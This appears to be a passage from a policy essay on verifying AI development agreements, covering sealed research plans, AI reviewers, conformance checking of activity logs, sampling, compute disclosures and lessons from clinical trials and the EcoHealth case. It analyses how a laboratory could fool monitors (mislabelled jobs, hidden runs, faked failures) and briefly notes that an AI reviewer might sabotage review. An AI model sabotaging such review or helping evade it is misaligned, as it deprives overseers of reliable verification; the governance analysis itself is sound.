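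Reporting only totals doesn't fully protect a laboratory's secrets, because a series of totals could still reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published papers, the series might reveal when the next model is due. The other side can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better AI.

The article's central claim is that these problems make each other worse. Better AI makes monitoring more accurate, but it also makes it easier to extract secrets from the data monitors collect. If the two sides share less to protect those secrets, they leave more doubt about whether each is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more monitoring, which exposes more secrets.

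The article is about training runs, but its argument is probably stronger for research plans because they reveal more. A notice about a training run might contain one number, while the distillation plan contains an aim, a method and two datasets. A plan for original research would contain the idea itself.

Scher suggests that an AI system could screen a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell human inspectors only what matters for compliance. It might report that some code contains a new training algorithm without showing them the algorithm. An AI reviewer could likewise read the distillation plan before the work starts, approve it and report the hash of the version it read. The inspectorate would then know, without reading the plan, that the laboratory had sealed the version the reviewer approved.

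An AI reviewer would recover much of what is lost by sealing the plans, but it would have to be trusted. Scher notes that the reviewer must be hard to fool and must not try to sabotage the process, and that inspectors would have to be sure the right review happens every time. A laboratory with its own copy of the reviewer could also try hundreds of wordings in private until one passed. If the inspectorate ran the reviewer on its own computers instead, the laboratory would have to send the inspectorate its plans.

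Both sides might accept a computer that neither controls alone. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both parties can physically secure, where software could analyse sensitive data confidentially. They list these clusters among the infrastructure that states would still have to build.

Even a very short finding reveals something. "This code contains a new training algorithm" would be valuable to a competitor. Answering only "permitted" or "not permitted" would reveal less, but a laboratory that was refused would want reasons, and someone would eventually have to read the plan to settle the dispute.

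War on the Rocks proposes testing any such arrangement for *filterability*, which requires that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. AI review with limited output is an attempt to meet this test. The article calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring of large-scale computing can pass the test against a hostile state, and nobody has shown that reviewing research plans would be any easier.

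An agreement could reduce the problem by giving different people different parts of the plan. The inspectorate could read the limits on time, computing, agents and model size from the start, since these reveal relatively little about a single project. The names of the datasets and the repository could stay sealed until the consistency check. Deciding who may read the aim and the method is harder, because a competitor would most like to read those parts, but a reviewer can't judge the project without them.

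## How a plan is compared with an activity log

The laboratory's log covers hundreds of projects, so inspectors first have to work out which entries belong to the distillation project. They can do this reliably only if each job carries a *project identifier*, a number that links it to one declared plan.

### Which jobs belong to which plan

Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 AI chips (the numbers in this example are invented). Over the project's 12 weeks, the chips could supply 20.16 million GPU-hours, which inspectors divide up as follows.

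| Use of the chips | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a project identifier | 18,600,000 | 92.3% |
| Idle, according to the laboratory | 1,400,000 | 6.9% |
| Jobs without an identifier | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| No entry in the log | 60,000 | 0.3% |

Inspectors get this first result before they open any plan. The unassigned jobs matter even though they look negligible, because their 100,000 GPU-hours would cover the distillation project two and a half times. The laboratory could avoid most of them by having its scheduling software reject any job without an identifier. The 60,000 GPU-hours with no entry are more worrying, because inspectors have no job to ask about.

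Our laboratory could hide much more work on chips it reports as idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to track how AI companies use their chips. It counts spare chips, downtime and newly delivered racks as idle, and its example company leaves 7 percent of its computing idle. About the same share of our laboratory's computing would be enough for 35 distillation projects, so inspectors would want evidence, such as power readings, that the chips really were idle.

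AI agents make the linking harder, because one instruction to an agent can lead to dozens of jobs. Dean and Larsen propose that the log entry for each research job point to the agent that started the job and to any jobs and agents the job started. Inspectors could then follow a chain of jobs back to its beginning and check that every job carries the same identifier.

An engineer can still put the wrong number on a job. Inspectors can catch some of these cases by checking other fields in the log. For example, a job that runs the distillation project's code under another project's number needs an explanation.

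Some work belongs to several projects, such as cleaning a dataset that five teams will use. The laboratory could assign it to a separate project called "shared infrastructure". That project would need its own plan and its own limit on GPU-hours, because otherwise engineers would soon use it for any job that was hard to classify.

### The distillation project's log

The jobs with the distillation project's number used 52,000 GPU-hours in total, but the laboratory declared at most 40,000. Inspectors can quickly attribute 6,000 of the extra 12,000 GPU-hours to reruns of failed jobs, because a rerun has the same code version, data and launch command as an earlier job that failed.

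The other 6,000 GPU-hours were used for a training run that isn't in any step of the plan. The run used the declared data and repository, and it produced a smaller model than the released one. It therefore passes the plan's other numerical checks, and inspectors notice it only because the total is too high. If the laboratory had asked for 60,000 GPU-hours to be safe, the total would have matched too.

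Reruns are also worth checking, because a laboratory could stop a forbidden experiment shortly before the end, record it as a failure and still learn what it wanted to know. Inspectors can check whether the log contains a hardware or software error from when the experiment stopped, and whether anyone had already opened the results.

To find the extra run without relying on the total, inspectors have to compare the jobs with the steps of the plan.

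### Lining up steps and events

Companies make similar comparisons to check whether their procedures were followed. For example, a company that requires two people to approve every large order may want to know whether they did. *Conformance checking* is a family of techniques for comparing such a procedure with the record of what happened. It is part of process mining, the study of event logs. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst and his colleagues did much to develop this field.

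The leading techniques use an *alignment*, which *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes as a search for the permitted sequence of steps closest to the recorded one. A step that appears in both sequences is a match. A recorded event with no corresponding permitted step is a *log move*, and a permitted step with no corresponding recorded event is a *model move*. Log moves and model moves add penalties, matches add none, and the best alignment is the one with the lowest total penalty.

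Suppose the distillation plan has four steps: generate the training text, train the small model, evaluate it, and delete the spare copies. After inspectors merge each rerun with the job it repeats and group the remaining jobs by step, the log has five events.

| Step in the plan | Event in the log | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate training text | Generate training text | Match | 0 |
| Train small model | Train small model | Match | 0 |
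| None | Train another small model | Log move | 1 |
| Evaluate | Evaluate | Match | 0 |
| Delete spare copies | Delete spare copies | Match | 0 |

This alignment costs 1. To turn the cost into a score, called *fitness*, inspectors compare it with the worst possible alignment:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst alignment).

In the worst alignment, all four steps and all five events are unmatched, so the cost is 9. The best alignment has a cost of 1, so the fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) calculates fitness the same way for an example whose worst alignment has three missing steps and seven unmatched events, for a cost of 10. The best cost is 3, so the fitness is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

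The result is less definite than it looks in the table, because either training run could match the declared step and both alignments would cost 1. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) notes that an algorithm may return any one of several equally good alignments. The alignment shows one more training run than the plan declared, but inspectors need the size, data and timing of each run to decide which one the laboratory had declared.

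Research also makes the best alignment difficult to find. Engineers train a model, evaluate it, change a setting and train again, and a plan that allows such loops allows an enormous number of sequences. The literature review *Conformance checking* (2020) describes finding the best alignment for a large log as NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. It also describes a method that splits the problem and comes very close to the exact score.

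As *I Will Survive* (2022) explains, an approximate algorithm of this kind may return an alignment with a higher cost than the best one, but never a lower cost. If each log or model move has a cost of one, the algorithm may therefore report too many departures, but not too few. *I Will Survive* also presents an algorithm that checks events as they arrive. At a laboratory, such a check could warn an engineer that a job doesn't fit the plan while there is still time to file an amendment.

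### Why a high score can hide the important event

A fitness of 0.89 sounds like a good result for a project with an undeclared training run, and the same run would lower the score even less in a bigger project. If the plan had 100 steps and the log had the same 100 plus the extra run, the fitness would be 1 − 1/201, or 0.995. If the inspectorate averaged the original project's score with those of 399 projects that matched perfectly, the average would be 0.9997.

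A harmless project can also score worse. Suppose a second team follows the same four steps but evaluates its model three times instead of once. The two extra evaluations are not in the plan, so its six-event log has a fitness of 1 − 2/10, or 0.80.

Inspectors can correct this by giving some departures a higher cost. Each log move or visible model move usually costs 1, but *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* notes that the costs can be set flexibly. For example, an undeclared training run could cost 20 while every other departure still costs 1.

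| Project | Departure | Fitness with equal costs | Fitness with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation project | One extra training run | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Second team | Two extra evaluations | 0.80 | 0.93 |

For the distillation project, the best alignment now costs 20 and the worst costs 47, of which the two training runs account for 40 and the other three events and four steps for 7. The second team's best alignment costs 2 and its worst costs 29. The order of the two projects has reversed, as an inspector would want.

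The parties may not agree on the weights. Weighting each job by its GPU-hours is seemingly neutral, but it would give small experiments almost no weight, and the estimate that Scher cites suggests that many important ideas need only a few chips. A laboratory that knew the weights could also plan its undeclared work around them.

A simpler remedy is to treat the list of departures, rather than the score, as the result. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) records a penalty for each type of activity alongside the overall fitness. For the distillation project, an inspector would then see a penalty of 1 for training and 0 for everything else. The score may still help the inspector decide which of 400 projects' lists to read first.

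Fitness is also uninformative when a plan is vague. If a plan allows any activity in any order, every event matches and the fitness is always 1. Process mining has a separate measure for this, *precision*, which is low when a process model allows much more than people actually do. A reviewer can't calculate a plan's precision before there is a log, but could calculate it for a laboratory's earlier plans and ask for more detail if it was always low.

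### Deciding what a job was

Comparing a plan with a log in this way works only if somebody has already translated the log into the plan's terms. A real log entry might be a command to run a script with a particular settings file. Nobody can tell whether that command matches the step "train the small model" without knowing what the script does.

A laboratory could exploit the translation by calling a training run an evaluation. The alignment would then contain a third or fourth evaluation, which would look harmless. Inspectors would have to check the label against other evidence, such as whether the job changed a model's parameters or saved a new model file.

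In 2011, Petkovic, Prandi and Zannone audited whether data had been used for its stated purpose by representing that purpose as a process and checking whether the logged actions fitted it. This method suits hospitals, where treating a patient follows a fairly regular course, better than it suits research. There is no standard process for inventing a cheaper way to train a model, so the laboratory has to supply the steps itself. The method also faces Tschantz and colleagues' objection that actions that fit one purpose may fit another just as well.

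In 2014, Gorla and colleagues compared Android apps' behaviour with their descriptions, without needing a list of steps. They grouped apps with similar descriptions and looked for ones that behaved unusually for their group. For example, a calculator that reads the user's location would be unusual, although map apps normally do this.

An inspectorate could likewise compare the distillation project with other distillation projects. If most of them train three to ten models and one trains 200, inspectors would have a reason to look at it, even if its plan was vague enough to allow that many. But an app store has many apps of each kind, whereas only a few laboratories do frontier research. If all these laboratories used distillation projects to test ideas for their flagship models, none of the projects would look unusual.

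A language model could do much of the translation by reading a job's code and settings, comparing them with the plan and suggesting which step the job belongs to. Scher considers automated methods such as code review the best way to monitor declared organisations. Companies already use AI tools to review code, but these mostly look for bugs and security holes, so an inspectorate would have to adapt them.

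The laboratory would also have to let the model read its code without letting competitors read it. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post, describes a design in which an open-source language model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that its hardware isolates from the rest. The model carries out only commands on the private data that both parties have agreed on. One such command might list every job that matches no step of the plan.

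Whether a language model would be accurate enough for this comparison depends on how often it misses real departures and how often it flags jobs that match their plans. Suppose the laboratory logs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them depart from their plans. The model flags 90 of the 100, but also flags 1 percent of the jobs that match. Only about 8 percent of the 1,089 flagged jobs are then real departures. Inspectors could handle that if each false alarm took five minutes to clear, but not if each one required interviewing an engineer.

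Before relying on the model, the inspectorate could measure both rates by taking finished projects whose history nobody disputes, inserting some jobs that don't belong, and counting how many the model finds. The laboratory would have to contribute some of the test cases, because an outsider may not know what a convincing disguise looks like. Labels written by an honest engineer would also make the test easier than labels written to fool the model.

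### How many jobs to check by hand

However good the software is, inspectors will want to examine some jobs themselves. They need to know how many to choose. If a share p of all jobs depart from their plans, and inspectors pick n jobs at random, then

chance of missing every departure ≈ (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 of 100,000 jobs depart from the plan, the share of departures, p, is 0.001. Inspectors then need to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen jobs to reduce the chance of missing every departure to 5 percent. At two hours per job, this takes 6,000 hours.

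Random checks work much better if the departures are large jobs. Suppose the 100 jobs used 5 percent of the computing. Inspectors could pick GPU-hours at random instead of jobs, and examine the job each GPU-hour belongs to. A job that used a thousand times as much computing as another would be a thousand times as likely to come up. The chance p that a draw hits a departure is now 0.05, so 59 draws give a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one.

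The same method works poorly if the departures are small. If the 100 jobs used only 0.01 percent of the computing, inspectors would need about 30,000 draws, ten times as many as if they had picked jobs with equal probability. Since they can't know in advance whether departures will be large or small, they should probably use both methods.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every departure they see. If they recognise only half, they need 119 draws instead of 59. The laboratory must not know which jobs the inspectors will choose, so it should commit to the log's contents before they draw, for example by sending the inspectorate a hash of the log.

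Sampling is much better at detecting repeated departures from a plan than a single one. The extra run in the distillation project used 6,000 of the 18.6 million GPU-hours the laboratory had assigned to projects. Fifty-nine draws weighted by computing would have about a 2 percent chance of including it. If inspectors already suspected the distillation project, they could draw only from its 52,000 GPU-hours, and 25 draws would have about a 95 percent chance of including the run. Inspectors can use the automated comparison, which can cover every job, to decide where to look, and the sample to help check whether the laboratory labels its jobs honestly.

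### Sorting the work afterwards

A laboratory could also classify its jobs after they run, without using plans. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (10 November 2026), Lifland proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the computing they can see matches the reported division and that the company isn't hiding other computing.

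Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. He argues that nearly every scheme for slowing AI down needs reports like these, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules. Amodei's waiting period would need them too. Auditors would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs was running the new model, and that the company wasn't getting the same research done through models it serves to outsiders.

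Dean and Larsen published a more detailed version a week later. Each entry in the company's database would record GPU-hours, and the other fields would depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | What the log would hold |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, links to related jobs and agents |
| Serving customers | Customer's key or login, chip type, time, model, amount of text, whether the company trains on it |
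| Internal use of models | Internal key, chip type, time, model, amount of text, whether the company trains on it, links to research jobs it started |
| Monitoring | Owner, chip type, time, model, amount of text, link to the work that it monitors |

For the last three types, the company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised to retain no data. A research team could exploit this exception by buying its own company's service through an outside customer.

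AI classifiers and people would then sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely, but the broad category is useful because it doesn't depend on what the engineers intended. If the March run's training method would also improve the flagship, the run counts as capabilities work.

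Such a broad category is tolerable because Dean and Larsen want to limit capabilities work rather than ban it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. A company that disliked the classification of the March run could still do the run within the 15 percent. Under a ban on capabilities research, the same rule would forbid much ordinary product and safety work.

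An earlier proposal tried to avoid having to classify research as safety or capabilities. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies set aside a minimum share of their computing for safety research and publish all the code and results from it, with limited exceptions. The group thought that a regulator would find it very hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, partly because companies know more about their own work and partly because much research is both. If a company used this share for capabilities research, it would pay for the computing and its competitors would get the benefit. This would discourage companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, but a company might also keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make that research less useful.

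### What the auditors would sample and how wrong they might be

Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish its figures about every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each one uses.

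If wrongly classified projects used 5 percent of the non-capabilities computing, the sampling formula gives 30 draws a 79 percent chance of including at least one of them. Two reports with fresh draws would have a 95 percent chance. But a reader would still have to recognise the mistake from a description that the company wrote, perhaps after the project had finished, and a description of the March run as work on a cheaper product would look normal.

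Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at around 6 percent even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. That estimate assumes the extra measures would work as intended, and the system doesn't exist yet. The attacks that worry them most include using outside computing and misclassifying capabilities work, both of which they note can happen without deliberate deception. They also write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

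An error of 6 percent matters more for some rules than for others. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities work might really be using 21 percent. A cap would be weaker but still useful. For our laboratory, 6 percent of 12 weeks' computing is about 1.2 million GPU-hours, enough for 30 distillation projects. A forbidden project of ordinary size could go undetected, so such a report could support a limit on the total but not a ban on particular research.

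The method still has a practical advantage over advance plans, because a company could start with records it mostly already has. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

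### What advance plans would add, and what they would cost

With a plan, inspectors could look for missing work as well as extra work. Auditors who classify finished jobs have no reason to notice that a team never evaluated its model, because nobody told them to expect an evaluation. In an alignment, the missing evaluation is a "model move", meaning a planned step with no matching event in the log. The team may have run out of time, or nobody may have cared whether the small model was good enough for customers.

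Plans would also make it harder for the company to fit its descriptions to the evidence. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company can wait to describe a project until it knows what the log contains and which projects the auditor has sampled. If the company had sealed a plan beforehand, the auditor could open it and compare it with both the log and the later description. The company would then have to explain the extra training run in the distillation project separately, even if the whole project belonged in the non-capabilities category.

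The staff time required would probably be manageable. Suppose our laboratory runs 400 research projects in 12 weeks, and each plan takes its staff five hours to write and the inspectorate three hours to review. The plans would then take 3,200 hours, or about seven people working full time. Two amendments per project, each taking an hour to write and an hour to review, would require between three and four more people.

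Waiting for approval could be a greater burden. If the inspectorate took three days to approve each plan and each amendment, a project with two amendments would spend nine of its 84 days waiting, unless the team had other work to do. The laboratory would also have to reveal its ideas before benefiting from them, whereas a report on how it divides its computing can leave them out.

An agreement could combine the two systems. The laboratory would classify all its computing afterwards, but would have to file plans in advance only for projects it wanted to count as non-capabilities work. It could seal the plans, and auditors would open the 30 they drew at random. This would protect most of the laboratory's secrets and save most of the reviewers' time. But, as usual with sealed plans, nobody could review a project before the work began.

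## Innocent departures from research plans

An auditor who opens 30 sealed plans will find departures even if every project is honest. A departure deserves attention if honest projects seldom depart from their plans, but the auditor learns almost nothing from it if most of them do. In the earlier odds example, only 5 percent of permitted projects were assumed to contain a run that the plan doesn't explain. Measured rates of departure in medicine and psychology are much higher.

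### Clinical trials

Before testing a treatment on patients, medical researchers usually have to register the outcomes they will use to judge it, for much the same reason psychologists preregister their analyses. A trial of a heart drug might have deaths within a year as its main, or *primary*, outcome and a dozen *secondary outcomes* such as blood pressure.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each report with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan), or with a public registry if they couldn't find a protocol from before the trial began.

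| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Trials that left out a primary outcome | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| Secondary outcomes that appeared in the report | 451 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes that the report did not identify as new | 365, or 5.4 per trial |

The team accepted any change that the researchers declared in their report, so the 87 percent excludes declared changes. The researchers declared few changes and identified only 14 percent of their new outcomes as new.

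Three people compared the plan with the report for each trial, which took between one and seven hours. They recorded 756 discrepancies and later learned that two were mistakes. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, but the low number of known mistakes suggests that careful people can compare a plan with a report fairly reliably when the plan lists definite items.

Some of these departures probably weren't innocent in the ordinary sense. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31 percent. Eight of those studies also examined whether the switching favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in half the trials. But the trials were permitted research, so the odds calculation should count them as permitted projects, whatever the researchers' motives.

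The rate also varied between journals. Only 1 of 22 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out a primary outcome, compared with 4 of 5 in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the rate depends partly on editors, authors and the quality of the plans, so an agreement might be able to lower it.

These figures apply only loosely to AI because the team compared plans with published papers, not laboratory records. A doctor may have measured an outcome and left it out of the paper, in which case an activity log would contain the measurement and match the plan. But a trial has a fixed design and changes slowly, while an AI team may change its mind several times a week.

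### Psychology experiments

Psychologists' plans aren't much better. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined studies with a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* from 2015 to 2017. They found 38 plans but excluded 11 because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details.

Two raters compared the other 27 plans with the published studies on six points, including the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical analysis. Only two studies followed their plan on every point. One had departures that were all disclosed, and the remaining 24 each had at least one that wasn't fully disclosed. The analysis differed from the plan in 18 studies, the exclusion rules in 17 and the sample size in 11.

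The raters gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so the true rate may be higher. But the sample is small, and these researchers were among the first in their field to write such plans. Later researchers may have improved with practice.

Many of the departures were also trivial. One team had planned to stop recruiting at 80 children but recruited 81 by mistake. An inspectorate with no tolerance for error would have to count this as a departure, although it would learn nothing from it about the team's intentions.

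### Laboratory audits

Audits of animal research could provide a closer comparison, because they can examine what researchers did rather than what they published. A committee approves a protocol for the experiments, then oversees the work through *post-approval monitoring*, which *The status of postapproval monitoring operation* describes as one of the committee's most important responsibilities. But *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, a review of research on these committees, found "surprisingly few" studies of the results, including whether researchers comply.

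Some figures exist for a simpler duty, which is to have a committee periodically review the work again. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, used records from about 75 research facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The share of reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6 percent in 2011 to 2.7 percent in 2015. The share of researchers who kept working during a lapse fell from 47.2 percent in 2012 to 7.4 percent in 2015.

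A similar improvement occurred in a smaller programme that monitored 25 projects by research trainees. According to *Continuous research monitoring improves the quality of research conduct and compliance*, 43 percent of projects had their regulatory documents in order at the initial visit, and 77 percent did later. Many of the others had not yet obtained all their approvals.

These two studies mostly measure paperwork, so neither shows how often laboratory work departs from its plan. They suggest that compliance can improve quickly once someone starts measuring it, although other changes may have contributed. An inspectorate should therefore expect poor compliance in the first year and shouldn't conclude much from it.

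### Measuring the rate in an AI laboratory

Studies of published papers in medicine and psychology can't give an AI inspectorate the rate of innocent departures to expect in activity logs. A log records every crashed job and restart, whereas researchers seldom report in a paper that they had to repeat a measurement. A strict comparison of a plan with a log would therefore find many departures that those studies could not.

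Laboratories could measure the rate of innocent departures by running a trial period in which they file plans but face no penalty for departing from them. If a laboratory ran 400 projects in 12 weeks and 5 percent contained an unexplained run, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Researchers could then see which fields of the plan cause most of the departures and rewrite the form.

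But a laboratory that knew the purpose of the trial could be deliberately careless, so that its honest projects often appeared to depart from their plans. The inspectorate would then have to set generous tolerances, which the laboratory could exploit later. The inspectorate could limit this by running trials at several competing laboratories and asking the one with the most apparent departures why it had so many more than the others.

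### The odds again

Suppose again that 20 of every thousand projects are forbidden. If 60 percent of permitted projects and 90 percent of forbidden ones show a discrepancy, a project with a discrepancy has only a 3 percent chance of being forbidden. Inspectors in the earlier example did just as well without any plans.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates for permitted projects, including those from medicine.

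| Permitted projects with a discrepancy | Where the rate comes from | Permitted projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | Any undeclared discrepancy in the 67 trials | 853 | 2% |
| 60% | Invented | 588 | 3% |
| 31% | Primary outcomes, median of the 2015 review | 304 | 6% |
| 19% | Missing primary outcomes in the 67 trials | 186 | 9% |
| 5% | Invented | 49 | 27% |

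The table's figures for the lower rates are optimistic because they assume inspectors still catch 90 percent of forbidden projects. An inspectorate that ignores small departures would ignore some small violations too. If it caught only half the forbidden projects at the 19 percent rate, the chance would be 5 percent instead of 9.

Still, the difference between the first and fourth rows is encouraging. Both cover the same 67 trials, but the number of flagged projects falls by more than three quarters when inspectors look only for missing primary outcomes. Much of the problem may therefore come from what inspectors choose to count.

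### Tolerances

The simplest remedy is a *tolerance*, an amount by which a project may differ from its plan without the team having to explain why. The distillation project declared 40,000 GPU-hours and used 52,000. Of the extra hours, 6,000 went to reruns and 6,000 to a training run that the plan didn't list. A tolerance of 20 percent would have allowed the team up to 48,000 GPU-hours. The reruns alone would have brought the total to 46,000, which is within that limit.

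But if no jobs had failed, the unlisted run would also have brought the total to 46,000, and nobody would have asked about it. It is better to apply the tolerance only to reruns, so that the unlisted run needs an explanation whatever the total.

A laboratory can use a tolerance for forbidden work. If every project in our laboratory used an extra 20 percent, the extra would total about 3.7 million GPU-hours in 12 weeks, enough for 93 distillation projects. Restricting the tolerance to reruns makes this harder, but a team could still fake some failures to justify reruns.

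The inspectorate can reduce the loss by setting a second, tighter limit for the whole laboratory. Bad luck mostly averages out over many projects. Suppose that reruns add 10 percent to a typical project, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 400 projects are of similar size and fail independently, the standard deviation of their average is

10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 percentage points.

A laboratory whose reruns added 15 percent overall would then be ten standard deviations above the expected figure, even if each of its projects stayed within its own limit of 20 percent. But one faulty network switch can spoil jobs in dozens of projects, so the laboratory's limit would need to be higher than this formula gives.

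### A threshold of importance

Even a small departure from some parts of a plan matters, while departures from other parts hardly matter. An agreement could divide a plan's fields into primary and secondary, as medical researchers do with outcomes. For the distillation project, the primary fields might be the models trained, the data, the method and the use of the result. The number of jobs and the dates would be secondary, and inspectors would look at them only if they already had another reason to.

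Under this rule, a project that finished a week late would not need an explanation, but the unlisted run would need one, because it produced a model that wasn't in the plan.

The parties need to agree on which fields are important before the work starts. When Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about the 58 trials, the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that changing outcomes was acceptable if the main results were unaffected. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and published none of the letters. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none either. An inspectorate would get similar answers from laboratories if it tried to decide what was important after finding a discrepancy.

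If inspectors ignore departures below a threshold, a violator learns where they aren't looking. A threshold based only on GPU-hours would let any small experiment through, so the threshold should depend on the kind of change as well as its size.

### Quick amendments

Research teams will only file amendments if doing so is easy. The clinical researchers only had to mention the change in their paper to avoid a discrepancy, but they usually didn't. AI engineers in a hurry are unlikely to do better if they have to fill in a long form and wait three days.

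When an engineer submits a job that doesn't fit the plan, the laboratory's scheduling software could display the mismatch and prompt the engineer for a one-line amendment. The inspectorate could accept changes to secondary fields automatically, so that the job starts at once, and hold only changes to primary fields for review. The engineer who wanted to train a second small model would then have had to declare the change before training it.

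Easy amendments can also make a plan worthless, because a team could file one every morning describing the work it wanted to do that day, and its log would always match. The inspectorate should therefore keep the original plan and compare the finished project with that as well as the amended version. If twelve small amendments have turned a project to develop a cheaper product into a test of a new training method, somebody should review them together.

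An amendment filed late, even by less than a day, should count as an explanation, which the inspectorate can accept or reject. Engineers sometimes fix things at night, so a late notice may be innocent. But a day is long enough to run a small experiment and see whether it worked, so a team allowed that long to file could declare only its failures.

### Question, explanation, records, access

Some discrepancies will remain, and the inspectorate needs a fixed procedure for them. The IAEA generally asks a state about an inconsistency before requesting access, and the inspectorate for an AI agreement could do much the same in four steps. The time limits below are illustrative.

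| Step | What happens with the unlisted run | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Inspectors name the job and ask why the plan doesn't include it | Within 2 days of finding it |
| Explanation | The laboratory replies that the first model was too slow for customers, so an engineer trained a smaller one | 5 days |
| Records | Inspectors read the code, the team's messages and the test results | 10 days |
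| Access | Inspectors interview the engineer and test both models | 20 days |

A good explanation can be checked against evidence. If the team trained a second model because the first was too slow, someone must have known that the first was too slow before the second run began. But the only evaluation in the log came after both runs. The engineer might reply that the training software displayed the model's speed during training. Inspectors can check this in the software's output, and if they find no such output, they have a reason to ask for access.

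Asking teams for an explanation and then checking their records can make up for a high rate of innocent departures. In the bad case, inspectors flag 588 permitted projects and 18 forbidden ones. As before, suppose 90 percent of the innocent teams and 30 percent of the violators give a satisfactory explanation. About 59 permitted and 13 forbidden projects then go on to the records check. If that check clears the same shares, about 6 permitted and 9 forbidden projects remain, so about 60 percent of those left are forbidden.

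This calculation assumes that a violator who gives a good explanation is no more likely to have good records. But a careful violator would prepare both, so the second step would probably work less well than the first. The process also takes a lot of time. If each question took the two sides five hours in total, 606 questions would take about 3,000 hours.

Asking first also warns the laboratory, so the agreement should require it to preserve all relevant records from the moment it receives the question, and should let inspectors skip a step if evidence might disappear. Giving the laboratory time to answer is still worthwhile, because most of the projects that inspectors flag will be innocent and each further step exposes more of the laboratory's secrets.

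### EcoHealth Alliance

An American dispute over virus research shows what can go wrong when these steps aren't clear. In 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gave EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, a grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do some of the work. The account here of events up to 2022 comes mainly from *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which NIH is part of.

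In 2016, NIH asked whether the project fell under a pause on funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth replied that this was very unlikely. It also offered to stop and tell NIH immediately if any of the altered viruses grew much better than expected. NIH decided that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition. By 2018, the grant's terms required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strains.

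In the terms of an AI agreement, this was an approved plan with a *trigger*, a result the researchers must report before going further. This was sensible because nobody can predict what an experiment will find.

EcoHealth's report on the year ending in May 2019 was due that September, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. NIH should have asked about the missing report within 30 days of the deadline but took almost two years. After reading the report, NIH concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported the experiment immediately.

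EcoHealth disputed almost all of this. It said that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's online system locked them out when the grant was renewed, and that NIH didn't answer their questions. It also said that it had described the same experiment in its previous report, in April 2018, and that NIH raised no concerns when they discussed that report in a call that July.

EcoHealth argued that the experiment had measured copies of the virus's genetic material, including copies from dead virus, rather than the amount of infectious virus. The difference between the strains had also disappeared by the end of the experiment, and the number of mice was small.

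The auditors did not judge the science. They found that EcoHealth had started the report online in July 2019, but no evidence that it had told NIH about being locked out. They agreed with NIH that a progress report does not count as immediate notice, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should give that notice.

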